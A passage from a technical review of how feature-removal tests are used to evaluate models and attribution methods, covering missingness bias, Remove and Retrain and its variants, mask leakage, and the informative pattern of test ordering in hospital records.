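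| Deleting the events | 7 events | Renumbered 1 to 7 | Seven, with longer gaps after 03:00 and 08:00 | No trace of the three |

The first three methods preserve the count and the time of every test, so they measure only what the values add. Deletion also changes the count. A model that links more tests to a higher risk would receive seven events instead of ten and might predict a lower risk, even if it had never used the values. The researcher would then attribute the change to the chemistry when it came from the number of events.

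Many clinical models receive the mask as a separate input, so a researcher who zeroes a value must also decide whether to update the mask. If the mask stays at "present", the input means that someone measured a zero. Changing it to "missing" means that nobody ordered the test, which can itself suggest a normal result.

Zero is not always a neutral value. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) standardizes its series, so filling with zero is the same as filling with the sample average. Even then, a model may have learned to associate that value with one outcome. Baer (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, points out that the same test could then give different results for different predicted classes. A mortality model, for example, might treat an average value as a sign of good health,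 so filling it in would change the predictions for dying patients much more than those for healthy ones.

Placeholders can fail to preserve length when the model groups characters into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) replaces letters of DNA with N, the symbol for an unknown letter. The model DNABERT-2 merges common strings of letters into single tokens, and scattered Ns break these strings up. Sequences of 512 letters averaged 111.5 tokens before masking, 186.2 after 50 replacements and 445.9 after 300. The accuracy lost as more letters are replaced therefore reflects both the missing DNA and an input with up to four times as many tokens. HyenaDNA, also in the comparison, doesn't have this problem.

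Attention is the operation by which a transformer passes information between tokens. Hiding tokens from it avoids both renumbering and changing the tokenization. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this method instead of deletion for that reason. However, the remaining events keep their numbers, so the model may still be able to detect that something is missing and where.

### Blacked-out images and missingness bias

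In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed early on how much a fill value can distort predictions. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared two image classifiers. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, slides filters across the image and can't accept missing pixels, so they painted the patches black. ViT-S, a vision transformer, turns each patch into a token, so they dropped the tokens for the removed patches before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens kept their original positions.

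ResNet-50's predictions on intact images were spread roughly evenly across the classes. With half the patches blacked out at random, they shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares looks something like a crossword, so the pattern of removed patches had itself become image content. Even with only a quarter of the image blacked out, the network's changed predictions were mostly unrelated to the original subject. ViT-S still predicted the full range of classes, and when its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

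The loss of useful content can't explain ResNet-50's errors, because its answers also changed rapidly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. Filling the removed patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias but left some of the content behind, and the researchers could still roughly recognise the subject of a completely blurred image.

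Part of the difference between the two classifiers comes from their architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S as well, it showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further. Comparing the two removal methods within ViT-S is the fairer test, and the benefit of dropping tokens is smaller there than in the comparison between classifiers.

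The bias also affects attribution. LIME, a common attribution method, switches regions of an image off at random and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions under different colours overlapped little more than randomly chosen regions would. Blacking out the top-ranked regions changed ResNet-50's answers about as fast as blacking out random ones, so this common check couldn't distinguish a good explanation from a meaningless one. When regions were removed from ViT-S by dropping tokens, its own LIME ranking clearly outperformed a random one.

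Training ResNet-50 on images with half their patches blacked out, an approach related to Remove and Retrain, removed much of the bias. The same approach hardly changed how ViT-S responded to dropped tokens.

Later work shows that using a transformer isn't enough by itself. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out irrelevant patches in a brain scan, and a vision transformer changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random removal:

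$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\text{class shares after removal} \,\|\, \text{class shares before removal}\bigr)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If a model predicts a tumour for 50% of intact scans and 10% of masked ones, the bias is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.37. The measure does not detect errors that cancel out, such as when equal numbers of tumour scans and healthy scans swap labels. It can also be high when the model responds sensibly. If 30% of scans show a tumour and a researcher masks everything, the most accurate strategy left is to answer "healthy" every time, which gives a bias of 0.36.

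Sridhar and colleagues then correct the bias without retraining the model. They apply a linear transformation, *Wz + b*, to the model's output scores *z*, and choose *W* and *b* so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the intact one. For a two-class problem, the correction has only six parameters. It reduced the bias in an image classifier, a language model and boosted decision trees, and often matched or outperformed retraining. Fitting a separate correction for each fraction of missing features worked better than using a single correction for all fractions.

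The result suggests that much of missingness bias is a fairly simple shift in the outputs. But the correction is designed to reproduce the original answer even when the mask covers the tumour, and a researcher who uses it is testing a slightly different model.

### Two frames or the whole clip

The researcher also has to choose how much of the input to change. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) studies models that estimate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The input is a 32-frame ultrasound clip. Experts have traced the ventricle in only two frames, one when it is fullest and one when it is emptiest.

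Han and Kim replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. As a control, they did the same to a region of equal area outside the ventricle, and subtracted the change this caused:

$$u = |\mathrm{EF}_{\text{ventricle replaced}} - \mathrm{EF}_{\text{original}}| - |\mathrm{EF}_{\text{control replaced}} - \mathrm{EF}_{\text{original}}|$$

They also replaced the region that an attribution method had highlighted. For VideoMAE, a video transformer, the conclusion depended on how many frames they altered.

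| Frames altered | Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control | Cases in which neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The two traced frames | 0.95 times | 95% |
| All 32 frames | 2.0 times | 62% |

Altering two frames moved the prediction by 1.73 percentage points for the ventricle and 1.82 for the control. The other 30 frames still showed the ventricle and were enough to keep the prediction stable, so the small change does not show that the model ignores the ventricle. The same could happen when deleting two of thirty creatinine results from a hospital record.

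The whole-clip test also distinguished two models that looked similar by the usual measure, the overlap between the highlighted region and the expert's tracing. This overlap was 3.55 times chance for VideoMAE and 4.20 times chance for R(2+1)D, a convolutional network. But replacing the ventricle affected R(2+1)D six times as much as replacing the control did, while for VideoMAE the effect was twice as large. Repeating the replacements with new random pixels gave consistent results, with a reliability of 0.90 to 0.98.

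Han and Kim avoided filling the region with zeros because, they argue, the model could respond to a black patch in the middle of an ultrasound scan regardless of what the patch covers. They say the direction of the resulting error is unknown. They didn't measure its size, but the crossword predictions make the concern credible.

Their own replacement is also limited, because it destroys the structure of the ventricle but leaves the surrounding heart muscle, which moves with every beat. A model that estimated the ejection fraction from that muscle would count as not using the ventricle, although it would be using much the same information.

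### Cues that spread through a network

Researchers often remove information from a model's internal activations instead of its input. By then, other parts of the network may already have copies of it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how quickly this copying happens in image classifiers. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water, so a classifier can learn to use the background as a cue.

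Wang and Lu ran each classifier on an original image and on a copy with the opposite kind of background. At one layer at a time, they took the activations at the background's location in the original and replaced them with those from the copy. The rest of the network then ran as usual. For layer *l* they calculated

$$W_l = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{score after replacement at layer } l}{\text{original score} - \text{score for the copy}}$$

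where the score is the classifier's output for its original answer. A value of 1 means that the replacement undoes the background's whole effect, and 0 means that it undoes none of it.

Replacement in early layers undid most of the effect, but replacement in later layers did not. Wang and Lu count a cue as locked in once W stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive layers. This happened for 86.2% to 93.1% of the cues they examined, depending on the dataset and classifier, and the median lock-in point was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. They examined only cues whose removal from the image had clearly lowered the score, so these percentages don't apply to backgrounds in general.

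According to the paper's subtitle, classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". The background was in the input image, and the researchers removed its trace from one location after the network had passed the information on. The subtitle doesn't mean that a classifier remembers a background it never received.

The editing itself could have caused the pattern, so Wang and Lu included a sham edit. They replaced a background with another of the same kind, such as one lake with another. This changes the same area in the same way but leaves the cue in place. The sham edit didn't reproduce the pattern, and neither did replacing random regions of the same size. Replacing neighbouring regions had an intermediate effect, probably because nearby activations share information. Enlarging the replaced area delayed lock-in but did not prevent it.

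Some lock-in is inevitable in a vision transformer. The model usually takes its answer from one extra token, the class token, which Wang and Lu never replace. By the final layers most of the useful information has moved into that token, so replacing the image tokens is bound to have little effect. How early lock-in happens is therefore more informative than whether it happens. The lock-in point also predicted the effect of a separately trained correction, which they had not used to define that point. Accuracy on the hardest group of images was 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points higher when they applied the correction before the lock-in point instead of after.

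A small effect from removing activations late in a network is therefore weak evidence that the content didn't matter. Removing the content from the input or an early layer is a better test.

### When a removed block takes context with it

Removing parts of the network can also cause the opposite error, making a component look far more important than it is. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) studies convolutional networks that label every position in a sequence, for example with which of two populations that stretch of a chromosome comes from. A convolution's output depends only on a limited window of positions, called its receptive field. In these networks, the first block has a window of 9 positions, and eight further blocks widen it to 2,049. To measure what the later blocks contribute, a researcher can either remove them from the trained network or train a network without them.

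The two answers differ greatly because of normalization, a routine step that rescales activations to keep them in a convenient range. When a normalization layer pools its statistics over the sequence, it computes

$$z_t = \gamma\,\frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where x_t is the activation at position *t*, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the whole sequence, and γ and β are learned constants. Suppose that σ and γ are 1 and β is 0. An activation of 2 becomes +1 if the sequence's mean is 1, but −1 if the mean is 3. Each output therefore depends on every position in the sequence, however narrow the convolution's window is. A researcher who alters one position at a time could easily miss this, because each position changes the mean only slightly.

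The mean is very informative when labels come in long runs, because it indicates which label is more common in the sequence, and that label is correct at almost every position. In Tian's synthetic data, the best possible accuracy was 0.976 using all 4,096 positions and about 0.548 using only nine. A network with a nine-position window and pooled normalization reached 0.967.

Each wide block contains its own normalization layers, so removing the block from a trained network also removes layers that the remaining weights depend on. The rest of the network then can't recover the summary of the sequence. A network trained without the wide blocks learns to get the summary from the normalization layers it has.

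| Data | Normalization | Accuracy lost by removing the blocks | Accuracy lost by training without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated genomes, five difficulty levels | Pooled over the sequence | 0.351 | 0.042 | 8.3 |
| Real human chromosomes | Pooled over the sequence | 0.292 | 0.018 | 16.1 |
| Simulated genomes, one difficulty level | Pooled over the sequence | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |
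| Simulated genomes, one difficulty level | Separate for each position | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |

The last two rows have the same task, architecture and random seeds, and differ only in normalization. Without pooling, the wide blocks are the only source of distant context, so both methods show a large loss, but with pooling the network can do nearly as well without those blocks. Tian tested five kinds of normalization in this setting. The ratio was 1.1 to 1.3 for the three that don't pool the current input over the sequence, and 9.1 to 9.8 for the two that do. This is strong evidence that pooling causes the disagreement, and that ordinary adaptation during retraining accounts for only a small part of it.

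Removal can also suggest a false trend. When Tian removed a smaller group of wide blocks, the share of above-chance accuracy that survived fell from 0.79 on the easiest task to 0.28 on the hardest, which made the network seem to need distant context much more on hard tasks. After retraining, the share fell only from 0.97 to 0.90.

The effect depends on long runs of the same label. With 0.29 label changes per sequence, the wider window helped 8.3 times as much without pooling as with it, but with about ten changes it helped only 1.3 times as much. The figure of 16.1 for real chromosomes is a rough estimate because it comes from one chromosome, one pair of populations and three training runs.

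### What a frozen-model test can establish

The loss of 0.351 correctly measures the effect of removing the wide blocks from the trained network, but it is a poor estimate of how much less accurate a network would be if it were trained without them. Frozen-model tests on inputs have the same limitation. If replacing the ventricle changes a prediction much more than replacing an equal area elsewhere, the model depends on the ventricle, but another model might do as well by following the heart muscle.

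An unchanged prediction is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the content or may get the same information from another frame, another layer or a structural proxy.

If swapping plausible laboratory values among the Bern patients lowered a mortality model's AUROC, that would show the model relies on the values. The researcher would have to train a new model to find out whether the choice of tests could replace those values.

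## Retraining experiments: how masks and leftover features keep accuracy high

Retraining avoids the unfamiliar inputs of frozen-model tests, but the retrained model can learn from the alterations themselves. Its accuracy may therefore stay high even if the removed content mattered a great deal.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers use retraining to judge attribution methods for images. If a method has found the pixels that matter, a model trained and tested without those pixels should do badly.

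### Remove and Retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the standard version of this test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR). (Sara Hooker, the first author, is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier, and use an attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
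2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 10%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers for each condition and averaged the results.
4. Repeat with larger shares, up to 90%, and plot accuracy against the share removed.

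The faster accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores. For comparison, the researchers also remove random pixels.

Unlike in a leave-out importance test, each image loses different pixels, so the pattern of missing pixels may itself predict the class.

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

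The label y depends only on z. Only the first four entries of the vector **a** are nonzero, so only four features contain z, while the noise η affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon began to fall, which made the worst ranking look like a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone. Accuracy probably drops early without retraining because the original model uses those 12 features to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. A retrained model can estimate and subtract η using the four alone.

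The difference was much larger on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced a trained classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, an extreme case of missingness bias. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input, and a random tenth of the pixels contains most of the information a classifier needs.

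Hooker and colleagues warn that this redundancy also weakens the test. If a record stores a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, accuracy falls only when both are removed. They therefore remove features in several stages, expecting accuracy to drop sharply when the last copy is removed.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts ROAR to text and recomputes the importance scores after each round of removal. Once Celsius is removed, a retrained model has to rely on Fahrenheit, which should then get a high score and be removed in the next round. The method replaces words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, because the length of a text itself carries information. However, the positions of the placeholders remain visible.

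### A puzzle in the ROAR results

When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images, removing those ranked highest by three common attribution methods lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Accuracy was 66.8% to 70.4% with these methods and 63.5% with random removal.

A fourth method, SmoothGrad, gave stranger results. It scores a pixel by how the classifier's output responds to a small change in that pixel, averaged over 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the 15 responses before averaging them. On Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, a classifier trained on intact images reached 66.7% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of new classifiers given only a tenth of the pixels.

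| Pixels left in the image | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked 10% | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.2% |
| Lowest-ranked 10% | 65.0% | 12.4% | 38.1% |

Hooker and colleagues found that accuracy hardly fell when they removed the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, and they conclude that SmoothGrad is worse than a random guess. But the 10% of pixels it ranked highest were enough on their own for almost full accuracy, and a random 10% were not, so its ranking can't be meaningless. Something other than a poor attribution must have kept accuracy high after the removal, and later work suggests several explanations.

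### Mask leakage

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trace part of the problem to the mask. Let Y be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. The chain rule splits the information that x′ and M together contain about Y in two ways:

$$I(x',M;Y) = I(M;Y) + I(x';Y \mid M)$$

$$I(x',M;Y) = I(x';Y) + I(M;Y \mid x')$$

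Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

$$I(x';Y) = I(x';Y \mid M) + I(M;Y) - I(M;Y \mid x')$$

- **I(x′;Y)** is all the information about the class in the altered image. It limits how accurate the retrained classifier can be. With two equally common classes and 0.5 bits, for example, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 89%.
- **I(x′;Y|M)** is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows which pixels are missing. ROAR is meant to measure this.
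- **I(M;Y)** is what the pattern of missing pixels reveals about the class by itself.
- **I(M;Y|x′)** is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. Rong and colleagues call this term the mitigator, because it offsets the one before it.

If the researcher fills the gaps with a recognisable colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image. The mask then provides no information beyond what is already in the image, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask's information counts towards the result.

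Rong and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. In a version with a single row of six pixels, the object is two bright pixels on a dark background. They are the first two pixels in one class and the last two in the other. A perfect attribution method picks out the bright pixels, and the researcher paints them grey. An image from the first class becomes grey, grey, dark, dark, dark, dark, and one from the second becomes dark, dark, dark, dark, grey, grey. A new classifier can learn where the grey is and get every answer right, so ROAR gives a perfect attribution the worst possible score. If the researcher had painted the pixels dark instead, the two images would be identical.

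| Fill colour | I(x′;Y\|M) | I(M;Y) | I(M;Y\|x′) | I(x′;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Dark, like the background | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

Both cases remove the bright pixels and differ only in how visible the mask is. In photographs, the mask can also preserve an object's outline. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) blacks out whole objects and finds that the shape of the black area still helps a classifier recognise sunglasses and obelisks.

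Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a classifier on masks alone, without pixel values. The masks came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from a smoothed form of integrated gradients, an attribution method, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a classifier trained on the full images. Another small network identified the pixels the researchers had filled in with almost no errors, so the mitigator was close to zero.

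An accuracy of 80% seems too high to come from outlines alone. An attribution method computes its scores from a classifier that has processed the intact image, so the mask may also encode that classifier's prediction. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had already warned that ROAR lets the new model learn predictions encoded in the choice of features. Its alternative, EVAL-X, trains the evaluation model on random masks, which are unrelated to the class, so the model can't learn to predict the class from them.

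### Hiding the removal

Rong and colleagues keep the mask but try to make it hard to detect. Their method, noisy linear imputation, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the four direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the four diagonal neighbours})$$

Each neighbour that is also missing adds another equation with its own unknown, and a computer solves all the equations together. The researchers then add a little random noise, because otherwise a model could learn to spot pixels that fit the formula exactly.

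They tested the new fill by removing pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. A good attribution method should make accuracy fall quickly in the first order and slowly in the second, so both orders should rank the methods similarly. With a fixed fill colour, the rankings differed, and the smoothed form of integrated gradients was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. The table gives the rank correlation between the two orders for eight methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

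| Dataset and test | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Food-101, with retraining | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Food-101, without retraining | 0.32 | −0.03 |

On CIFAR-10, the rankings with and without retraining were also similar once the researchers used the new fill, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. They concluded that retraining was unnecessary and called the procedure without it Remove and Debias (ROAD). ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

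The results are much weaker on Food-101, which has larger photographs. The last row of the table shows the results for ROAD, where the new fill removed the little agreement that the fixed colour had produced. Rong and colleagues point out that the curves for different methods were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that ROAD could not reliably tell the methods apart on Food-101.

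The new fill did not lower accuracy much either. When the researchers removed the 90% of pixels that smoothed integrated gradients ranked highest and retrained, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 65.2% with the fixed colour and 60.4% with the new fill. Either the fill hid the mask only partly, or the remaining pixels were still very informative.

### Blurred masks get better scores

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) describes a bias that makes uninformative attributions look good, whereas mask leakage makes good ones look bad. Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished attribution maps without using the image, the label or the model. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that this blurring cannot add information about the model. If ROAR measured only how well a map reflects the model, blurring should not reliably improve the score.

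They first use a two-pixel example to show that the score can improve even when all information about the model is lost. Suppose each pixel is black or white at random, and the class is the colour of the first. The model's attribution map is equally likely to rank either pixel higher. A new classifier trained with the top-ranked pixel removed reaches 75% accuracy, because the first pixel survives in half the cases and the classifier guesses correctly in half of the rest.

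Replacing both scores with their sum and subtracting a little from the second makes every map rank the first pixel higher, whatever the model relies on. The maps no longer contain any information about the model, but the pixel that matters is always the one removed. Accuracy falls to 50%, which is an improvement under ROAR.

Song and colleagues then blurred maps for the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and CUB-200 (bird photographs). They used two filters, nine kinds of map (including some that don't depend on the model) and three removal shares. A Gaussian filter lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. A maximum filter, which replaces each score with the highest score nearby, lowered it in 74. Under ROAD the counts were 78 and 76, so ROAD's less visible fill did not remove the bias. These counts show only the direction of each change, and some changes were small.

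This is probably because neighbouring pixels are so similar. Rong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10. When a mask removes scattered pixels, their neighbours still contain most of the same information, whereas a blurred mask removes whole patches. Song and colleagues show how large the effect can be with two random masks on CUB-200, neither of which contains any information about the model.

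| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels removed | Accuracy, one rectangle removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

They also measured the blurriness of unprocessed masks by total variation, which is low when neighbouring values are similar. Across attribution methods, this measure accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed. This correlation is weaker evidence than the results from random masks, because a good attribution method might well produce smooth masks by picking out whole objects.

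Researchers still rely on ROAR. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, calls it one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a steeper ROAR curve on CIFAR-10 as evidence that its method finds the most important pixels. Accuracy falls to about 30% when half of the pixels are removed. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the masks' total variation alongside such scores, which would help readers judge how much of the drop comes from smoothness.

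### Moving the image instead of erasing pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to erasing pixels at all. They generated data with 64 features that each differed between the two classes, so a retrained model could still do well with only a few of them left. On this data, ROAR and ROAD produced the same curves for the correct attribution and for noisy versions of it.

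GOAR treats the attribution as a direction and moves the whole image a short way against it. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, then turns the result back into a realistic image. The researchers retrain on these images and count how many the new classifier gets wrong at any stage of the process. GOAR separated the correct attribution from the noisy ones. On the Adult income data, where the researchers knew the correct scores from a simple model, GOAR's results correlated at 0.97 with one measure of correctness, while ROAR's correlated at −0.75.

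Without the diffusion step, however, every attribution method ranked below random, because the new classifier learned to recognise the subtracted pattern. Leakage is therefore not limited to masks. GOAR also depends on a generative model that may restore some of the removed content or add new content.

### The sign issue

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that ROAR expects too much of an attribution method. Let N be all the features, S the ones that the method ranks highest, and y the class. ROAR assumes that removing S leaves almost no information about the class:

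$$\tilde{I}(N \setminus S;\, y) \approx 0$$

The tilde means that the information refers to the altered data. Cai and colleagues say there is residual information, one form of residual signal, when this quantity is much greater than zero. A classifier might have ignored useful features during its original training, or relied on only one of two copies of a feature. A correct attribution would then give the unused features low scores.

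The cause they examine most closely is the sign of the scores. Attribution methods often give a pixel a negative score when it counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so strongly negative pixels stay in the image until the end, even though they matter a lot to the classifier.

Suppose a dataset has ten kinds of vehicle, with 100 photographs of each. Open water appears in 90 of the ship photographs, 60 of the seaplane photographs and none of the others. The classifier treats water as a sign of a ship, so water gets a positive score in a ship photograph and a negative score in a seaplane photograph. ROAR therefore paints over the water in the ship photographs and leaves it in the seaplane photographs.

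| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ships with visible water | 90 | 0 |
| Seaplanes with visible water | 60 | 60 |
| Chance that a photograph with water shows a seaplane | 40% | 100% |
| Information in water about whether the vehicle is a seaplane | 0.09 bits | 0.23 bits |

The water behind the seaplanes has not changed, but it now identifies them perfectly because the removal took the water out of the ship images. Cai and colleagues prove that such features become more informative after removal. They show a similar effect in images of handwritten digits, where the negative pixels of a 7 form something like a 1.

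A pixel can get a negative attribution score even when it supports the correct class, because classifiers usually convert the raw scores for each class into probabilities that add up to one. If a pixel raises the correct class's raw score by 0.5 and every other class's by 1, the probability of the correct class falls.

One remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so that ROAR also removes the water behind the seaplanes. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest. They ranked pixels with integrated gradients, then retrained on either the highest-ranked tenth or the lowest-ranked tenth.

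| Dataset | Random 10% left | Lowest-ranked 10% left (ROAR) | Highest-ranked 10% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL10 (larger photographs) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

Integrated gradients ranks below random on all three datasets under ROAR, but under the new test it ranks above random and above the two other methods Cai and colleagues tried.

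They also propose freezing most of the classifier and retraining only its last layer on a tenth of the data, to save time and stay closer to the original model. They estimate this is 100 times faster than full retraining. With this method, the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels gave 96.5% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 32.9% for a random tenth. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 31.6% against 19.1%.

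The sign issue fits the Birdsnap puzzle well. SmoothGrad's ranking has large positive scores at one end and large negative scores at the other, and both ends were enough for nearly full accuracy. Squaring moves the large negative scores to the top, after which the lowest-ranked tenth gave only 12.4% accuracy. But signs can't be the whole explanation, because when Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of three methods without averaging over noisy copies, the methods became only slightly better than random. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while weaker methods removed scattered pixels, so the blurriness bias may account for some of the remaining difference.

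Cai and colleagues' remedy also creates a mask, because it keeps the top pixels and fills in the rest. Rong and colleagues show that the same identity applies to that order of removal, so some of the 83.9% on CIFAR-10 could come from the shape of the area that was kept. Retraining only the last layer should reduce this risk, because the frozen layers can't adapt to the mask.

Cai and colleagues also count it in their test's favour that it ranks integrated gradients first, as theory predicts. This is somewhat circular, since the test is meant to find out which method is best. On ImageNet with a transformer called SwinT, integrated gradients did hardly better than random, with 9.9% accuracy against 8.0% when a tenth of the pixels remained. They blame the attribution method and may be right, but the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell whether the method or the test is at fault.

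### What flat accuracy can mean

Suppose a researcher removes the ten laboratory results with the highest attribution scores from each patient's record, retrains a mortality model and finds that its accuracy hasn't changed. The attribution method may have picked results that don't matter. In that case, removing ten random results should reduce accuracy at least as much, and keeping only the ten highest-scoring results should give no better accuracy than keeping ten random ones.

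The results may instead have mattered to the original model but have substitutes elsewhere in the record, as urea can substitute for creatinine. The researcher could test this by removing related results together or by recomputing the scores after each round of removal. If accuracy dropped only after several rounds, that would suggest the record contains redundant information.

The removal may also have created a new structural proxy. If the attribution method tends to pick troponin for heart attack patients and bilirubin for liver failure patients, the gaps indicate who has which disease. Training a model on only the positions of the gaps, as Rong and colleagues did with image masks, would show how well the gaps predict death.

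A researcher can avoid creating such gaps by removing the same features from every record. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does this for tables of income and credit data. It averages each feature's scores over everyone in the training set, replaces the top features with their training averages in every record, and retrains the model. Because the mask is the same for everyone, it can't predict anything. However, this test can evaluate only the overall ranking, not the explanation of any single prediction.

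Removing a column can still leave substitutes for it in the data. The income table has a separate yes-or-no column for each value of a category, so even without the "married" column, a "no" in all the other marital-status columns identifies the married people.

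## Hospital records: predicting from which tests were ordered and when

In the image benchmarks, researchers created the masks by removing pixels, whereas hospital records already have gaps because doctors choose which tests each patient gets. Doctors may base those choices on observations that aren't recorded in any data field. If a doctor notices that a patient looks grey and confused and orders six extra blood tests, those orders may be the only trace of the observation in the data, even if every result is normal.

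### More tests for sicker patients

The patients who died in Bern had received 15.11 different tests on average, and the survivors 10.46. Nakas and colleagues also give the standard deviations, 4.03 and 4.43, and these four numbers are enough to estimate how well the count predicts death. If the counts in each group followed a normal distribution, the AUROC would be

$$\Phi\left(\frac{15.11 - 10.46}{\sqrt{4.03^2 + 4.43^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.776) = 0.78$$

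where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The measured value was 0.786. The groups still overlap a lot. Under the same assumption, about one survivor in seven had more tests than the average patient who died.

The best model from Bern reached an AUROC of 0.912 on records in which missing tests stayed missing, so its input included which tests were missing as well as the results of the others. The same type of model reached 0.870 on records whose gaps the researchers had filled with plausible estimates. Some of the difference may come from the pattern of missing tests, although Nakas and colleagues also tuned the better model more carefully.

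Showing that sicker patients have fuller records requires a measure of illness that doesn't depend on the record itself. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) used the ASA class, a rating that an anaesthetist gives after examining a patient and consulting the available information. Class 1 is a healthy patient, and class 4 is a patient with a severe disease that constantly threatens life. The study covered 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia in New York and counted the days in the previous year on which each had at least one laboratory result or medication order.

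| ASA class | Patients | Average days with laboratory results | Adjusted ratio to class 1 | Average days with medication orders | Adjusted ratio to class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,263 | 2.9 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4,779 | 3.0 | 1.47 | 1.6 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2,499 | 5.7 | 3.38 | 4.1 | 4.78 |
| 4 | 459 | 9.4 | 5.05 | 7.5 | 6.85 |

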